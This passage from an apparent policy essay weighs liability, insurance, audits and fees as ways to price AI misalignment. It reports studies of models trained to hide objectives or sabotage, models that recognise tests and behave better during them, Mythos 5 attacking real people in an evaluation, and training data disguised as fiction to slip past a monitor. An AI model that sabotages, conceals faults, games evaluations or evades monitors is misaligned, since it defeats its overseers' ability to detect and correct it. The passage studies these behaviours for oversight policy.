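Such a rule protects developers less than it seems to, because victims may learn from the report where to look for evidence. If officials inform a company that a particular model destroyed its data, the company no longer needs the report to sue. Keeping the report's findings from victims would protect the developer, but it would leave victims without compensation and weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the next incident. Officials should therefore notify victims even if the report remains confidential.

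Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody punishes them for finding problems. This makes sense for near misses and minor incidents with no identifiable victim, but it would be a bad rule for break-ins, where the victim has a damaged system to repair and may not know what caused the damage.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how the law can reward confession with almost no loss of deterrence. Suppose a violation carries a $10 million fine and regulators catch one offender in five. An offender who keeps quiet expects to pay $2 million. If the law charges those who confess slightly less than that, they will confess, and breaking the rule will cost them almost as much as before. Waiving the fine completely would also produce confessions, but it would remove the deterrent.

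That discount works for fines, but reducing compensation would make victims pay for it. Suppose a developer must compensate its victims in full, and its model has done $50 million of damage to a company that doesn't know what happened. If the developer stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone will trace the damage to it. Reporting costs the developer $50 million, while silence costs it an expected $5 million. Reporting would be cheaper only if the law added a penalty of more than $450 million for concealment. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would raise the expected cost of silence to only $5.1 million.

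Insurance would narrow the gap because, if an insurer pays the victim, the developer loses only its deductible and perhaps pays a higher premium the next year. Liability policies also usually require customers to notify the insurer promptly. Even without insurance, a concealment penalty of just over $50 million would be enough if mandatory logs and employee protections raised the chance of tracing the damage to 50%.

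## Can any of these tools reach misalignment before it does harm?

A penalty for concealment can make a developer report damage that its model has already done. Latent misalignment has done no damage yet, so there is no victim to compensate and often no incident to report. A developer will pay for it in advance only if three conditions hold:

1. Someone can detect the misalignment, or a reliable sign of it.
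2. Someone who can do something about it expects to bear the loss.
3. The payment falls before the harm.

The third condition is strict because fear of a future lawsuit, though it can change what a company does today, is too weak when the company couldn't pay the damages. A developer has to pay an insurance premium or a near-miss award while it can still afford to and still has time to repair the model.

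### How far each tool reaches

| Tool | Frequent small harms | Rare harms with forerunners | Rare harms without forerunners | Diffuse harms with no plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | Partly, if victims sue together | Partly, up to what the developer can pay | Weakly, through fear of the disaster itself | No |
| Near-miss damages | Rarely | Yes, if courts allow them and developers can't just patch the symptom | No | No |
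| Compulsory insurance | Yes, where victims have a claim | Yes, if the insurer hears of near misses | Only by making the model more expensive to deploy | No |
| Incident reports | Rarely | Yes, if the legal definition is broad enough | No | No |
| Published risk assessments | Yes, if buyers can compare models | Yes | Only if an audit can find the fault | Partly |

Frequent small harms are the easiest to price, because the developer can lose money over early victims before its model harms many more. Suppose a model does $200 of damage on one job in a thousand, and customers give it 100 million jobs a year. That is $20 million of damage to 100,000 customers, none of whom would hire a lawyer over $200. They could sue together if somebody noticed the pattern, and an insurer that paid such claims would see it in its records. Publishing how often the model cheats would help buyers directly. Incident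 reports would usually miss the problem because each loss is too small to report.

When smaller incidents precede a disaster, near-miss damages are the only tool in the table that makes the developer pay for the harm its fault could have caused. Compensatory damages for the 2026 break-ins would have been tiny. Incident reports don't charge the developer anything, but an insurer can use them to justify a higher premium, or a court can use them as evidence for a larger award.

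Weil concedes that courts would have no near misses to punish in Lurkville, where dangerous models behave well until they cause a disaster. A rich developer might still fear the lawsuit that would follow, but it doesn't know whether its own model is dangerous. Its insurer doesn't know either, so the premium may lead the developer to deploy the model less widely, but not to make it safer.

In Slopolis, where capable models produce poor work that looks good, nobody has a claim, so neither damages nor insurance can help. Published assessments could help a little. If experts redid a sample of each model's policy analyses and published the error rates, a government department could choose the better model without anyone having to prove a loss.

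Developers have started to publish assessments of misalignment risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the risk from misaligned agents inside their own companies. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The report treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as one of three catastrophic threats.

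An investor or insurer would struggle to set a price from these documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then sets its risk ratings by feel, though he thinks it usually decides well. He tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Anthropic's newest model is "low", but an underwriter would need a numerical probability to price $10 billion of cover.

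The outside checks are also limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but an insurer would want a reviewer whose findings the developer couldn't suppress.

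### What audits for hidden objectives have found

Researchers measure how well an audit works by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the aim of exploiting flaws in how its training scored its answers, and trained it to conceal that aim. Three of four teams of human auditors found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

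But expert auditors are scarce, and nobody can play the same auditing game twice. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 follow-up from Anthropic, used AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Success depended on tools for reading the model's internal workings and searching its training data. An insurer would have these tools only if the developer granted access.

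Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test out of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. One kind of model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another writes code that passes the tests for an impossible problem and presents it as a complete solution. The researchers also trained every model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run.

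With ordinary conversation alone, the agent guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text rather than replying as an assistant. The agent succeeded in only 22% of runs on average when the suspect model had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then gone through the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. No tool helped much with those models.

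The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer models have long surpassed, so an audit today should do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely.

Human judgement still adds a lot. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who had two hours to identify the saboteurs classified all five models correctly.

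The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations, some of which contained explicit statements of intent to commit sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. An insurer that received only the summary would have offered two saboteurs the same price as the harmless models. These saboteurs were also easy cases, because the researchers hadn't trained them to hide.

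Audits can also report problems in models that have none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which an AI auditor read 50 answers from a Llama model that had not been given a hidden quirk. In 8% to 53% of trials, depending on the prompt, the auditor correctly concluded that the model had no quirk. Otherwise, it typically invented a vague goal, such as keeping users engaged. The 8% came from a prompt that forbade the model to deny having a goal, which made the test unfair.

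False alarms matter because a developer repairs a fault only if the repair noticeably improves its results. In the insurance example, the $40 million fix was worth buying only if unrepaired models failed inspection at least 45 percentage points more often than repaired ones. An audit that caught 58% of faults and never raised a false alarm would be good enough. An audit that caught 22% would not. If the first audit also accused 47% of sound models, which was the Llama auditor's best result, the gap would shrink to 11 points. (These rates come from different experiments, so the combination is only an illustration.)

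### Models that recognise a test

An audit may reveal little about how a model behaves at work if the model knows it is being audited. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

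A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring the effect on behavior, using an investigator with tools that read the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about whether the choices became better or worse, which an insurer would need to know.

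Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations in which it doesn't suspect a test, and never misbehaves when it suspects one. An audit of 2,100 conversations would find about 21 examples if the model never suspected a test. If it suspected one in 96% of them, only 84 conversations could reveal the misbehaviour, and there would be a 43% chance that none did. The real chance of missing it could be higher, because a model is most likely to suspect a test in the dramatic situations that auditors most want to examine.

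Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to draw conclusions about the alignment of Opus 4.6, according to the safety report that Anthropic published with the model (quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*). Apollo found no egregious misalignment in early versions of the model, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need access to models' internal workings, to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down.

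A bad test result is more informative than a good one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

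An insurer should therefore raise premiums a lot for a bad result and cut them only a little for a clean one. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault. If an audit catches 22% of such faults and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 8%, which justifies a discount of about a fifth. If the audit catches 58%, the chance falls to about 4.5%.

### Would liability pay for better detection?

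The hopeful view is that detection is poor because incentives are weak. A developer that expected to pay for its models' failures would spend money on learning how to find them first.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how much an audit is worth to a developer. In the example, liability is strict, victims can trace the harm, and the developer can pay $20 billion. A developer that finds the fault can spend $40 million to save $164 million, a gain of $124 million. If it thinks one in ten of its models has such a fault, an audit that catches 22% of these faults is worth about $2.7 million per model, and one that catches 58% is worth about $7.2 million. Those sums would pay for a serious audit, but hardly for a long research programme.

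Better audits are worth more when the possible damage is larger. If the same fault could do $1 trillion of damage and the developer were worth more than that, the better audit would be worth almost $290 million more than the worse one. The largest developers may now be rich enough that liability would give them reason to fund a lot of research into detection. Trout's objection still applies, because rivals could copy whatever one company discovered. Under a negligence rule, a developer may also prefer not to look for faults at all.

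The 2026 incidents also gave researchers real misbehaviour to study. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan in the company's widest search for other break-ins picked out 9.2 million records for Claude to read more closely. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and both organisations investigated. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models. Their method compares a model's answers about what would be harmful with its subsequent actions, and an insurer could adapt it to test any developer's model.

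Testing can sometimes reveal differences between models before anyone gets hurt. In its sabotage tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to share the problem. A difference that large could support different premiums, although AISI cautions that it tried only a limited number of scenarios.

Researchers are also trying to predict misalignment before a model exists. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) does this from the data a developer plans to train on, and its forecasts were significantly better than chance. A developer could then change the data cheaply instead of repairing a finished model. Editing real training data this way often improved models' answers to multiple-choice questions about alignment, but it wasn't clear that their behaviour improved.

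All these methods work best in Schemeria, where models occasionally misbehave and people catch them. AISI looked for research sabotage in three earlier Anthropic models and found none. It noted that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's method might not catch this. Auditors can learn what to look for in the next group of models from those that misbehave early in the current one, but only if the models that wait share some measurable trait with the ones that don't.

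### Paying developers to pass

Once money depends on a test result, a developer will pay for whatever improves the result. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they lasted. Its engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI developer could accidentally produce a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them, just by retraining it every time it failed.

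*Alignment Forecasting* says that repeated safety training after failed tests may fit the model to those particular tests or teach it to hide its misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that some remedies do hide the problem. The treated models pass standard evaluations but misbehave again when something in the context triggers the behavior.

Even an honestly reported improvement can be hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the AISI tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. An insurer ought to give a discount only if the cause was better training, but an underwriter is unlikely to be able to tell if the two organisations that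 know most about the incident can't agree.

Inspecting the training data instead of the model wouldn't avoid the problem. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude for training data that would turn a small research model against its developer's intentions without triggering a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by disguising the behaviour as fiction or role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, and Anthropic has other defences. But a clean screening result would be weaker evidence for an insurer than it seems, particularly if the developer could keep adjusting its data until the monitor stopped flagging it.

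Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which covers the company's attempts to automate alignment training, acknowledges that standard behavioural audits are "only proxies for real-world misalignment". The company also didn't check whether the gains survived extensive further training on other tasks. Researchers who want accurate results can allow for these limits, but a finance department that wants a lower premium has no reason to.

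### Charges that do not wait for harm

Lawmakers could also charge developers a fee for bad audit results, without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit. Trout's proposed fee, based on surveys of experts, would also come before any harm, but it would give a developer a reason to fix a particular fault only if fixing it lowered the fee. A fee tied to audit results would fall when the developer fixed the fault, and it would work even if victims could never trace the harm or the developer could never pay for it.

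The right fee depends on how good the audit is. In the worked example, the fix costs $40 million and saves $4 million in lost sales, so to break even it must also save at least $36 million in expected fees.

| Faults the audit catches | Sound models it wrongly fails | Fee needed for a failed audit | Average fee for a sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0% | $62 million | $0 |
| 58% | 10% | $75 million | $7.5 million |
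| 22% | 10% | $300 million | $30 million |
| 58% | 47% | $327 million | $154 million |

A moderate fee is enough if the audit is good. With the worst audit in the table, a developer whose model has no fault pays an average of $154 million, almost as much as the $160 million of harm that the fix would prevent. A legislature that set fees before audits improved would mostly be taxing developers at random.

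A fee also gives developers a reason to game the audit. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million training its model to pass as often as a sound model would, without fixing the fault. At the $75 million fee, this would save $36 million in expected fees, as much as the real fix would, at an eighth of the cost.

A regulator could discourage developers from hiding faults by holding a deposit for years. The developer would store a copy of each model, and auditors would examine it again with newer tools before the regulator returned the money. The tools will probably improve in that time, and the stored model can't get better at hiding. If the deposit were $100 million and later auditors had an 80% chance of finding the fault, hiding it would cost $85 million on average, more than twice the price of the fix. A disaster could still happen in the meantime, but some money would already be set aside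 for the victims.

Required capital would work similarly. A developer whose model did badly in an audit might have to hold another $5 billion in safe assets for as long as the model was on sale. If holding those assets reduced its returns by 3% a year, it would lose $150 million annually, and the $5 billion would be available to pay damages. The requirement would cost less for a company that already kept that much cash, so the regulator might need to combine it with a fee.

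Regulators could also charge developers for being bad at finding faults. Outsiders would plant hidden behaviours in copies of a developer's model, as Treutlein and colleagues did, and the developer would pay more for each one its auditors missed. Training the released model to look good wouldn't reduce this charge. The main weakness is that planted faults may not resemble natural ones, so a developer could become excellent at finding planted faults and still miss natural ones.

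Fines for undisclosed findings would address faults that a developer discovers and conceals. Suppose disclosing a fault would cost the developer $75 million in fees, and there is a 20% chance that an employee or inspector would reveal the concealment. To deter concealment, the fine must exceed $375 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, but the European maximum, 3% of worldwide turnover, would exceed $375 million for a company with turnover above $12.5 billion.

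Used alone, a fine for concealment would give developers more reason not to test their models, since they can't conceal what they never learned. Charging them for an untested model as if it had failed an audit would remove that advantage. A developer could then only gain from an audit, provided someone else chose the auditor.

The charges might still discourage developers from being as frank as outsiders now rely on them to be. Anthropic publishes unflattering figures, such as the 43% for test awareness. If a higher figure meant a higher fee, the company would have a reason to define awareness more narrowly or stop measuring it. A regulator could reduce this risk by charging only for faults that outside auditors find or that the developer leaves unrepaired. A company that found, reported and fixed a fault would then pay only for the fix.
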